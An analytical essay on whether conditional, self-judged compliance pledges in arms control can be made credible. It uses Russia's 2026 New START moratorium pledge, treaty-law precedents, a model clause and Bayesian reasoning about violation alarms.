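# Whether self-judged compliance conditions in treaty commitments can be made credible

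## What a self-judged compliance condition is

A state that accepts a limit on its weapons may promise to keep it only while the other side does too. If that state alone decides whether the other side is complying, its promise has a self-judged compliance condition. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, made such a promise to the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, on 11 February 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and the United States, had expired six days before. Lavrov said Russia's moratorium on exceeding the treaty's limits would continue, but "only as long as the United States also does not exceed the aforementioned limits" (translation from *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS).

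Lavrov promised to keep to the numerical limits in the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, signed in 2010. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. His pledge did not cover each side's right under the treaty to inspect the other's bases, or the requirement that both report changes in their forces.

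The condition is also a set of numbers, this time for American forces. It was wider when President Vladimir Putin first made the offer in September 2025. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reports that he also wanted the United States to avoid steps that would upset the "existing balance of deterrence", and that he named preparations for missile-defence interceptors in space. With good enough data, anyone could determine whether a country has more than 1,550 warheads deployed, but no count can settle whether a balance of deterrence has been upset. Lavrov's sentence left out the wider condition, though that hardly proves Moscow dropped it.

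Lavrov never used a phrase like "in our judgment", but his condition still left the judging to Russia. He told the deputies that Russia would act on its own analysis of American military policy, which it carries out daily. New START had set up a joint commission, but the treaty was no longer in force, no court had jurisdiction, and the parties had not given anyone else the job of judging. Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, accurately reported for the Associated Press that Moscow will observe the limits for as long as it "sees" Washington doing the same.

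Lavrov did not say how Russia would respond if it stopped seeing American restraint, whether it would give notice, or whether it would have to explain its decision. In late 2025 Putin had been a little more definite about nuclear testing. If the United States tested, Russia would be "under obligation to take reciprocal measures", according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. Under Lavrov's pledge, Russia could match an American increase, exceed it, or not respond. Because Washington had never formally answered Putin's offer, an American increase would release Russia from its pledge without breaking any American promise.

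The promisor is the party that makes such a promise, and a counterpart is a party whose conduct the promisor judges. A violation finding is the promisor's formal statement that a counterpart has broken the agreement.

### Why states want such conditions

No world police force can make a state keep a treaty, and states seldom agree to let a court judge them. *The Cost of Credibility* (Guzman 2002) looked at 100 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that 80 had no clause sending disputes to a compulsory, neutral judge. Twelve of the other 20 were bilateral investment treaties. The sample is small and includes nothing later than May 1998, but Guzman's explanation still seems good. Damages in a domestic court move money from the loser to the winner, whereas a state that loses before an international tribunal suffers a loss of reputation with no offsetting gain to the other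 side. A tribunal therefore makes both sides more likely to comply, but leaves them jointly worse off if one of them breaks the agreement anyway. Guzman expects states to accept tribunals more readily when the stakes are low and there are many parties, which makes a tribunal less likely in a nuclear treaty between two rivals. An injured state is then left mostly with self-help, the simplest form of which is to stop performing its own obligations.

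States also fear holding back alone. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that, in a possible pact on artificial intelligence, restraint makes sense for a side only if it is confident enough that the other is held back too. In a paper on the same subject, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) calls the plausible advantage from defecting "tremendous". The larger that advantage, the less any government will want a promise that still binds it after the other side has stopped complying.

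A country's legislature may also approve a limit only if it includes a way out. In 2000 the Duma made the entry into force of START II, an earlier arms treaty, depend on American ratification of a set of 1997 agreements on missile defence. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* gives this as the reason formal negotiations on further cuts never began. No one had to judge whether the Duma's condition had been met, because ratification is a public act, but compliance with a warhead limit is much harder to see.

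### Three doubts about the promise

A counterpart can doubt whether a state that makes a promise like Lavrov's will stay while the others comply, whether it will leave or otherwise respond if they do not, and whether its finding of a violation will be true and believed.

Russia's statements within a single week gave grounds to doubt whether it would keep the moratorium. On 4 February 2026, the Russian Foreign Ministry declared in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation* (2026) that both parties were "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations" under the treaty and were free to choose their next steps. Seven days later, Lavrov announced that the moratorium held. The United States had given no official answer by either date, so the American response cannot explain Russia's change of position. A promisor's restraint can therefore depend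 on more than the condition it has announced.

A counterpart may doubt that the promisor would respond to cheating by leaving, because leaving hurts the promisor too. The promisor loses whatever the limits were worth to it and may start an arms race it would rather avoid. A counterpart tempted to cheat can therefore bet that the promisor will only protest. It is easier for the promisor to show that it is able to respond than that it is willing to. On ability, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead in adding warheads to its missiles if the United States began an expansion first. On willingness, Putin pointed to a precedent in the speech reprinted in *Putin makes nuclear treaty offer to US (FULL TEXT)* (eaarthnet, 2025). Russia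 had ended its unilateral moratorium on deploying ground-based short- and intermediate-range missiles, which he called a forced answer to similar deployments by the United States and other Western countries. If that account is right, Russia carried out its threat, but if it wanted the missiles anyway, it used the other side's conduct as an excuse.

New START left two accusations of violation unresolved. The Russian Foreign Ministry holds that American conduct amounted to a "material breach", which in treaty law is a violation grave enough to give the other side a right to suspend or end the treaty. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* that President Donald Trump has said the treaty "is being grossly violated". Both accusations could be true, or neither, and a third country has little evidence to judge by. As Guzman describes, without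 a disinterested adjudicator, the injured party cannot credibly show that the other was at fault.

A condition that eases one of these doubts can make another worse. If a promisor unconditionally promises to stay under 1,550 warheads, going over the limit breaks its word whatever the counterpart did, and damages its reputation. The prospect of that damage keeps the promisor under the limit while others comply. It may also keep it there when they cheat, and a cheat can count on that. If the promise is conditional on the counterpart's compliance, the promisor can leave after a violation without breaking its word, so its threat to leave is easier to believe.

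A self-judged condition releases the promisor when it declares a violation, whether or not one occurred. A promisor that wants to leave for other reasons can therefore do so by declaring a violation. If nobody can check the finding, the promisor can make a false one about as easily as a true one, and its promise to stay is weaker than it would be without the condition.

A good design would make leaving easy after a real violation and hard at all other times. The size of that difference depends mainly on whether others can tell a true finding of violation from a false one. A self-judged condition weakens the commitment to stay, but a state that would refuse an unconditional limit may accept a conditional one, and a weak commitment can still be better than none.

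### What checking can and cannot show

Verification is any means, agreed or unilateral, of checking whether a party keeps its obligations. States do much of it from outside the other party's territory, using their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which treaties call national technical means. Under Article X of New START, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means or hide its forces from them, with an exception for cover and concealment practices at intercontinental missile bases and for shelters against the weather.

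Satellite images can show silos and bombers parked on an airfield, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. New START relied on declarations and inspections for that count. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes a database in which each side declared the numbers, types and locations of its weapons limited by the treaty. Inspectors from the other side could then visit a base and compare what they found with the declaration.

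Verification also covers only what the treaty's rules count. New START counted each bomber as one warhead and did not track warheads once a side had taken them off deployed launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A state could therefore keep a large reserve in storage and still comply fully. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. A nervous promisor may well treat talk of using this permitted reserve as the start of a violation.

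Suppose a satellite image shows a crew removing the front section of a missile in its silo. The crew may be doing maintenance or fitting extra warheads. If the promisor announces a violation and the crew was doing maintenance, it has raised a false alarm. If it announces nothing and the crew was fitting warheads, it has missed a violation. Article VIII of the treaty required a party that saw that its own actions might look ambiguous to take steps to reassure the other, for instance by giving information in advance.

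If the promisor misses a violation, it is left holding back alone, which the condition was meant to prevent. A false alarm ends an agreement that was working. If the counterpart has made a matching conditional promise, the promisor's mistaken departure releases the counterpart as well. Requiring stronger evidence before finding a violation reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, unless the evidence itself improves.

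Even a correct finding may fail to convince anyone. A government that publishes a satellite image also reveals how good its satellites are, so it will often keep the evidence secret and ask others to trust it.

### The other ways to arrange it

A self-judged condition is one of several ways to design a commitment, and its merits are easiest to see in comparison with the others. The simplest design is an unconditional promise. President George W. Bush came close to making one in 2001, when he announced that the United States would cut its operationally deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 and suggested that Russia could do the same. Russia wanted a binding agreement, and the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002.

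A withdrawal clause lets a party leave a treaty by a set procedure. Under New START's Article XIV, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. This is also self-judgment, and it is broad because the events did not have to include a violation by anyone. But the party had to state the events in a notice to the other side, and the treaty ended only three months after the notice arrived.

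A joint commission, such as New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, brings the parties together to discuss doubtful cases in private. When there are only two parties, neither can outvote the other, so a commission can clear up a misunderstanding but will probably fail to settle an accusation that the accused denies. A court or an independent inspectorate can settle it because a third party makes the decision. New START's inspectors were not independent in this way, since each side sent its own people. The last design is technical verification that all sides can read, such as a sensor or a tamper-proof record whose output reaches the promisor, the counterpart and perhaps outsiders in the same form.

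| Design | Who judges the counterpart | On what evidence | What leaving costs the promisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | Nobody, since the promise does not depend on it | None needed | A broken word, even if the counterpart cheated first |
| Self-judged condition | The promisor | Its own intelligence and whatever the counterpart discloses | Little, unless others can show the finding to be false |
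| Withdrawal clause | The promisor, which also judges its own interests | Whatever it cites in its notice | Stated reasons, a waiting period and the end of the treaty |
| Joint commission | The parties together, each able to block | Data and explanations that they give each other | Delay, and blame for skipping the talks |
| Court or inspectorate | A neutral third party | Records, testimony, site visits | Much if the ruling favours the counterpart, little if it confirms the violation |
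| Technical verification that all can read | Each party for itself, from the same readings | Shared sensor data or records | Much while the readings show compliance |

Real agreements mix these. New START had a withdrawal clause, a commission, mutual inspections, protection for satellites and some data sharing. Together these improved the evidence, but each side still judged the other's compliance for itself. The provisions also helped the two parties more than third countries. Article VII let either side publish its totals, but both had to agree before anyone released site diagrams, coordinates or the unique identifiers of individual weapons. An outsider who wanted to check a violation finding against those details would therefore have needed the accused party's consent.

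## Writing the condition and deciding who judges

### Choosing the event that releases the promisor

A drafter must choose which event will release the promisor. A "full compliance" condition is the widest, since any departure from the agreement, however small, ends the promise. Material breach is narrower, and treaty law defines it. The narrowest is a countable limit, such as the 1,550 deployed warheads in Lavrov's pledge. The table shows how each condition would apply to things a counterpart could have done while New START was in force. The entries under material breach are estimates, because no court ruled on such a case under the treaty.

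| What the counterpart does | Released under "full compliance"? | Released under "material breach"? | Released under a limit of 1,550 warheads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a change in its forces a week late | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
| Refuses every inspection for a year | Yes | Probably, since the warhead count relied on inspections | No |
| Deploys 1,560 warheads | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
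| Deploys 3,000 warheads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builds missile-defence interceptors that the treaty allowed | No | No | No |

A condition of "full compliance" gives the promisor wide discretion, even though it sounds strict. When a treaty requires frequent reports on hundreds of missiles and bombers, one will eventually be late. A promisor that wants to leave can use the late report as a reason, while one that wants to stay has to overlook it, which shows that it never meant the condition as written.

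A countable limit avoids both problems. Its weakness, shown in the second row, is that the promisor has to stay even when the counterpart shuts out the inspectors who would do the counting. Lavrov's pledge has this gap. A drafter can close it by adding a second event, such as a refusal of agreed checks for a fixed number of days.

### The right that treaty law already gives

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* is the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 60 covers the response to a material breach, which a party commits if it repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, or if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. Read literally, this definition depends on the importance of the provision and not on the size of the violation, so holding 1,560 warheads, slightly over a treaty's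 limit, would be as much a material breach as holding 3,000. The main American restatement of foreign relations law also requires the violation to be "significant", which seems the more sensible reading, but the Convention's text does not contain the word.

In a treaty between two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. The treaty does not lapse automatically, and the injured party may prefer to keep it.

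When a treaty has three or more parties, Article 60 gives no injured party a right to end it alone. The other parties can terminate or suspend the treaty if they all agree, either with the violator only or among all parties. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. The right to suspend is wider for treaties in which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". Any other party may then suspend its own performance. Arms limits are an obvious candidate, because a state cannot keep its warheads below a ceiling towards one neighbour and above it towards another.

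Under Articles 65 to 67, the injured party notifies the others in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead by sending the others a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister.

After an objection, the parties must look for a settlement by the peaceful means in the United Nations Charter, which range from negotiation to a court. If they find no solution within twelve months, any of them may ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a conciliation commission. The two sides have 60 days to appoint four conciliators, those four have another 60 to choose a chair, and the commission then has a year to report. The whole process can take about 28 months from the objection, and it ends in a recommendation that neither side has to follow.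 Only disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, can go to the International Court of Justice under these articles at one party's request.

Few governments would stay under a warhead limit for 28 months while they believed that a rival was breaking it. Article 65 helps them a little, because a state that sent no notice may still invoke the breach later, when another party demands performance or accuses it of a violation. A state can therefore stop complying first and explain afterwards, but if its explanation fails, it becomes the violator. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it must follow these steps only as far as they reflect customary law. The exact timetable is less clearly part of customary law than the right to invoke a breach.

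A promisor can also lose the right to invoke a breach by waiting. Under Article 45, this happens if it knows the facts and then accepts, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty remains in operation. A government that notices a violation but wants to keep quiet for diplomatic reasons should at least record an objection.

A "full compliance" condition changes less about who judges than one might expect. The injured party also makes the first judgment under Article 60, and if the treaty has no court, that judgment may be the only one. The condition mainly lowers the threshold from the violation of an essential provision to any violation. Parties can agree to this because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60.

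The condition may also remove the legal procedure for suspending a commitment. If a state promises restraint "only as long as" others comply, the promise arguably ends automatically when they stop, so the state doesn't have to suspend it or notify anyone. When there are several parties, a violation by one can release the state from its promise to all of them, even if the violation hardly affects that state. The legal procedure is too slow for arms control, but a drafter can shorten the waiting periods and keep the requirements for notice and reasons, as well as the higher threshold.

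### When no treaty is in force

The Convention's rules on breach apply to treaties. If the promise is political, the promisor needs no legal release, because stopping breaks no legal duty, whether or not anyone has cheated. The condition still lets others know in advance which event will end the restraint, and if the promisor stops without that event, they can see that it has gone back on its word.

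A signature creates a small duty before ratification. Until a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join, Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This is much less than a duty to carry out the treaty. A signatory to a treaty on missile cuts could probably keep its old missiles, but not build so many new ones that the cuts became pointless.

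Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The suspension put verification at risk, and *Treaties in Limbo*, in the Fordham International Law Journal, treats verification as no less important to such a treaty than the limits. Under Article 72 of the Convention, a valid suspension releases the parties from performing the treaty between themselves, but they must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. A large build-up during the suspension might well be such an act.

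Once a treaty ends, Article 70 releases the parties from further performance but does not affect the rights and obligations that performance has already created. Russia and the United States can therefore still accuse each other of having violated New START while it was in force, but neither can now respond by suspending the treaty.

A government can also bind itself legally through a statement that no other government has accepted. In the early 1970s, Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. During the case, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the court held that these statements bound France and that the dispute therefore no longer existed.

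*Word Made Law*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, reprints the test the judges applied. A declaration binds if the state makes it publicly and intends "that it should become bound according to its terms". Nobody has to accept it or offer anything in return. The judges based the duty on good faith and refused to read an arbitrary power to reconsider into the French statements.

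The International Law Commission, the UN's legal drafting body, adopted the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Under these principles, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make binding declarations. A declaration must be clear and specific, and should be interpreted narrowly if its meaning is in doubt. The state may not revoke it arbitrarily, and it imposes no duties on other states unless they clearly accept them.

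Lavrov's pledge meets part of this test, since a foreign minister made it in public and with numerical limits. There is much less evidence of an intention to be legally bound. His ministry had disclaimed any obligation a week earlier, and governments generally use the word "moratorium" for restraint that they may lift. A court would probably call the pledge political. A state that wants others to rely on its word can remove this doubt by saying in one sentence whether it intends a legal obligation.

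### Gas reservations and supreme interests

States were writing compliance conditions a century ago. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries joined it with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts in a treaty. These reservations reduced the ban on using gas to a ban on using it first. Under France's reservation, the Protocol would automatically cease to bind France towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies failed to respect the ban.

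This condition was careful in that it released France from the ban only towards an enemy who broke it. The United States was more careful still when it joined in 1975, since its reservation covered only chemical weapons and left its promise on bacteriological weapons unconditional. The reservations were crude in other respects, because a single use by one ally of the enemy, in any quantity, was enough to release the promisor, who did not have to notify anyone or show any evidence.

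The reservations did not appoint a judge, so an army that believed gas had hit its troops would have decided for itself within days, long before any inquiry could report. Yet the condition referred to what the enemy did, not to what France thought the enemy had done, and lawyers attach great importance to that difference. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, define a self-judging clause as one that lets a state escape an obligation based on its subjective assessment of the circumstances, and find that such clauses nearly always contain express words like "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion".

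Neither the French reservation nor Lavrov's sentence is a self-judging clause by that definition. Both let the promisor judge whether the condition is met only because there is nobody else to do it. If a court or commission heard the case, Russia could not claim that its own opinion settled the number of American warheads. A promisor that leaves out "in our judgment" loses nothing in practice and keeps an objective standard in the text.

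Conditions of this kind have largely disappeared from chemical disarmament. Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention promise not to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and they may not make reservations to its articles. They can still withdraw by invoking their supreme interests, which is also the standard way to leave nuclear treaties.

Helfer, in an article on treaty exit, calls exit clauses "pervasive". Those in nuclear treaties are more demanding than most. Under Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), as under New START's exit clause, a party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An NPT party must give three months' notice, stating those events, to all the other parties and the UN Security Council. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences,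 required six months' notice.

The word "decides" makes this clause at least partly self-judging. Schill and Briese read it as letting the withdrawing state judge whether events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state may have less freedom to judge what counts as a supreme interest.

The American exit from the ABM Treaty shows why governments like such a clause. In the spring of 2001 President Bush spoke of changed circumstances since 1972. The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001) describes this as apparent preparation for a legal argument that circumstances had fundamentally changed. That argument is hard to win under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their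 remaining obligations. In December 2001 the United States instead invoked the withdrawal clause, and left six months later. It did not have to prove any of those points or accuse Russia of anything.

North Korea invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause in 1993. According to Bunn and Timerbaev in the digest of the Russian journal Yaderny Kontrol, it cited a joint South Korean and American military exercise and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Schill and Briese recount that Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider, and after intensive talks with Washington it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only that one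 day of notice left to serve. A drafter can prevent this by requiring a new notice and a new waiting period each time a state moves to withdraw.

Governments still disagree about how free a state is to withdraw. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the subject "especially controversial". Bunn and Timerbaev report that at the 2005 NPT review conference the United States claimed a "sovereign right" to withdraw, apparently for any reason, which they consider inconsistent with its position when it negotiated the treaty. The lawyer Egon Schwelb took a middle view, which *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* adopts, that the parties interpret the clause for themselves but each must decide in good faith.

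A withdrawal clause and a compliance condition can apply to the same dispute. When the United States left the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it accused Russia of a material breach and also gave notice under the withdrawal clause. But a party that withdraws must normally leave the whole treaty, whereas a compliance condition can release it from a single limit and let it resume that limit later.

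### Can a court review the judge?

In 1957 Judge Hersch Lauterpacht of the International Court of Justice argued that a government that alone decides how far it is legally bound "has undertaken no obligation". France had sued Norway over loans, after accepting the Court's jurisdiction except in matters that France itself considered domestic. Norway invoked the exception France had written to protect itself, as the rule of reciprocity allowed, and the Court dismissed the French claim. The majority did not address Lauterpacht's argument.

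The United States ran into the same problem soon afterwards. It sued Bulgaria for shooting down an airliner, and Bulgaria invoked an American exception much like the French one. American lawyers first argued that Bulgaria could not use the exception arbitrarily. In 1960 they withdrew the argument and the case, and declared that no tribunal could review a decision to invoke the exception. They gave up the claim rather than admit that a court might review their own government's use of it. Drafters of a self-judged condition should therefore read it as if the other party were applying it.

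The modern case law starts with *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States relied on a clause in the two countries' 1956 friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court held that it could decide whether the measures were necessary. It compared the clause with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action that a state "considers necessary". Because the friendship treaty did not contain the word "considers", necessity was not purely for the United States to judge. A state that wants to judge for itself has to say so in the treaty, even on a subject as sensitive as security.

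Argentina learned this after its economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, when foreign investors sued it under its investment treaty with the United States. The treaty's security clause, too, covered measures "necessary" for public order or essential security. Argentina argued that it could decide what was necessary, but successive tribunals rejected the argument. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) added that it would have reviewed Argentina's good faith even if the clause had been self-judging.

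In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice adopted good-faith review, a limited check that a party judged honestly and on a plausible basis. Djibouti had asked France for its investigation file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti in 1995. Their treaty on mutual assistance let a state refuse "if the requested State considers" that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France claimed exclusive discretion. The Court gave it "very considerable discretion", but held that it still had to act in good faith, which meant showing that its reasons for refusing were among those the treaty allowed. The Court found that France had met this requirement.

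France lost on a smaller point. Another article of the same treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the Court found that France had not properly done so. The Court ordered no remedy beyond that finding. According to the judges, giving reasons lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request to meet the objection.

In 2019 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) went further in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods and defended the restrictions under GATT Article XXI, which the judges in *Nicaragua* had treated as the model of a self-judging clause. The article covers action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in listed circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that it alone could apply any part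 of the clause. The United States, as a third party, agreed that a panel could not review the matter.

The panel divided the clause into parts. It decided for itself, as a question of fact, whether there was an emergency in international relations. It left Russia to judge in good faith which security interests were essential and which measures were necessary to protect them. But Russia had to explain those interests well enough to show that its claim was genuine, and the measures had to be at least minimally plausible as a way to protect them. Russia won on every part, and the United States called the report "seriously flawed".

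Good-faith review is light, but a state can fail it. In a dispute with Qatar, Saudi Arabia relied on an identically worded clause in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The panel accepted that the break in relations between the two countries was an emergency and that it could explain why Saudi Arabia kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel could not see why the break prevented Saudi Arabia from prosecuting a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes, since prosecution required no contact with any Qatari. Saudi Arabia appealed to a body that had stopped functioning, so the ruling never became binding.

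Some governments have responded with stronger wording. A 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru has a footnote under which a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" whenever a party invokes it. India has added annexes to its investment treaties that bar tribunals from reviewing security decisions. A promisor that insists on the final say can therefore still try to write it into the treaty, but its counterparts will infer something about its intentions from the attempt.

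All of these cases concern a state's judgment of its own interests, whereas a violation finding concerns another state's conduct. Courts give a government latitude in judging its own security partly because it knows its situation better than they do. But it does not know better than its counterpart how many warheads the counterpart has deployed. If a court reviewed a violation finding, it would have good reason to treat the alleged event as a fact to establish, as the WTO panel treated the emergency, and to leave only the choice of response to the promisor.

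### Giving reasons when there is no court

The obvious objection is that no court will get to review the promisor's judgment. Arms control treaties rarely give a court jurisdiction. New START had only its joint commission, and a political pledge like Lavrov's does not provide even that. The standard of review does little to constrain a promisor that expects no review.

A duty to give reasons constrains a promisor even without a judge. Once the promisor has named an event, a date and a provision, the counterpart can answer the charge, other governments can compare the two accounts, and the promisor finds it harder to change its story later. Schill and Briese treat reasons as a particularly important safeguard and describe how the Statute of the International Criminal Court uses them. A state may withhold a document if disclosure would, in its own opinion, harm its national security, but it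 must first look for a cooperative solution with the Court, perhaps by changing the request. If that fails, the state must give specific reasons, and the matter can go to the other member states or the Security Council.

In arms control, North Korea's case only partly supports the reply. Because North Korea stated its reasons in 1993, three governments had something definite to reject, and the notice period gave diplomats three months to act. But Washington also negotiated intensively in those months, so we cannot tell how much the duty to give reasons contributed. North Korea left anyway ten years later. Schill and Briese themselves describe the restraints as more political than legal.

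A duty to give reasons is also better at exposing bad arguments than false facts. When North Korea cited a military exercise as a ground for leaving a treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons, anyone could see that the ground was doubtful. If it had claimed instead that a neighbour was secretly building a bomb, outsiders would have needed evidence to judge the claim. Still, the duty places little burden on an honest promisor and gives its critics something to test, so it belongs in any condition of this kind, including a purely political one.

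### A model clause

A weak condition between two countries might read:

> Our country will observe the limits of the Agreement for as long as it considers that the other party is in full compliance.

It combines the widest trigger with express self-judgment, and requires neither notice nor reasons. An improved version could read:

> 1. Our country will deploy no more than 1,550 warheads. It intends this promise to be legally binding.
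>
> 2. It may suspend the promise only if the other party (a) deploys more than 1,550 warheads, or (b) refuses the checks listed in the annex for more than 30 days in a row.
>
> 3. Our country will itself decide whether either event has occurred, in good faith and on evidence it has examined. It does not claim that its finding is conclusive.
>
> 4. Before it suspends the promise, it will send a written notice to the other party and to the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The notice will name the event, give the relevant dates, places and numbers, describe the kind of evidence behind them and state what our country proposes to do.
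>
> 5. The other party may answer and may call a meeting, which our country will attend. Suspension may begin 60 days after the notice arrives, or 15 days after if our country finds that the other party has exceeded the limit by more than 100 warheads.
>
> 6. If the other party returns to the limit and restores the checks, our country will resume its promise within 30 days. Any later suspension requires a new notice and a new waiting period.
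>
> 7. Our country may not rely on an event it has known about for more than a year without sending a notice.

In this version the promisor remains the judge, as a nuclear power would probably insist. Paragraph 2 limits what the promisor may judge, and because the events are stated as facts, a commission or court that later obtained jurisdiction could examine them. If the government wants only a political commitment, it need change only the second sentence of paragraph 1, because no other paragraph depends on a court.

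The parties can negotiate the numbers, and the waiting period will be the hardest to settle. Sixty days gives an innocent counterpart time to explain a misunderstanding, but a guilty one could use the time to add warheads. The shorter period for a large excess limits that buildup, but it also tempts a promisor that wants to act quickly to exaggerate what it has found.

Intelligence services will resist paragraph 4. It requires the promisor to describe the kind of evidence, such as satellite images or an inspector's report, but not to release the evidence itself. That may be too little to convince a sceptical third country. The clause also does not specify how sure the promisor has to be before it sends the notice.

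## Setting the standard of proof

The promisor has to decide how sure it must be of a violation before it sends a notice under the model clause. That depends on how likely a violation is, given the evidence, and on how much the promisor would lose by being wrong. Analysts can estimate the likelihood, but only a government can weigh the losses, so it helps to consider the two separately.

### From an alarm to a probability

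As an illustration, suppose that before seeing new evidence, the promisor thinks there is a 5% chance that its counterpart is violating the limit. Suppose also that its monitoring has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if there is a violation and a 10% chance if there is none. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a violation, and the monitoring would raise an alarm in 40 of them. The other 950 cases would produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so after one alarm the chance of a violation is about 30%.

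The general method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a violation after an alarm are the odds before it, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the multiplier is 80/10, or 8, so one alarm raises them to 8 to 19. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 8 again, to 64 to 19, or a chance of about 77%. Promisors that start with different suspicions can therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same monitoring.

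| Chance of a violation before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Past treaties offer some help in choosing the starting figure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that states alleged a secret and serious violation only once under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, which all had extensive monitoring. The United States accused Russia 26 years after the INF Treaty entered into force. The three treaties were in force for a combined total of just over sixty years, so a starting figure of a few per cent does not look unreasonable. But this record includes only violations that somebody noticed, and a promisor that relies on a pledge without inspections has less reason to be so trusting.

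When violations are rare, even very good monitoring produces mostly false alarms. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes checking for nuclear warheads, which the treaty bans from orbit, by irradiating satellites and looking for signs of fission. The design has a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead in a constellation, and only one innocent satellite in a thousand would set off an alarm, but that still means up to about ten false alarms. If just one satellite carried a warhead, any given alarm would have roughly an 8% chance of being correct. The proposal therefore treats an alarm as a reason for a second inspection, from closer up or with a higher dose of radiation.

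### When two alarms count as one

The jump from 30% to 77% requires the second alarm to be independent of the first, meaning that whatever caused a false first alarm must not make a false second one more likely. Two reports from one intelligence source rarely meet this test. If an informant is lying, he will probably lie again. Two analysts who study the same satellite image can both mistake maintenance for the loading of warheads, and two agencies may unknowingly quote the same intercepted call.

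Suppose that a second report from the same source would confirm a true first alarm 90% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. The second report would then multiply the odds of a violation by only 1.8, raising its probability from 30% to 43%. A government that treated the report as independent would put the probability at 77%. It could make this mistake honestly, and treating a third or fourth report from the same source the same way would increase the error.

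A recent American accusation against China raised these problems. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno declared that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, CNN, 2026). China denied it. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the worldwide sensor network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, replied that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day.

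His reply is only weak evidence in China's favor. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It would probably have identified nothing if China had tested a much smaller device, or had muffled the explosion in a large cavern as DiNanno alleged. Since the network was about as likely to identify nothing with such a test as without one, his reply barely changes the odds that one took place.

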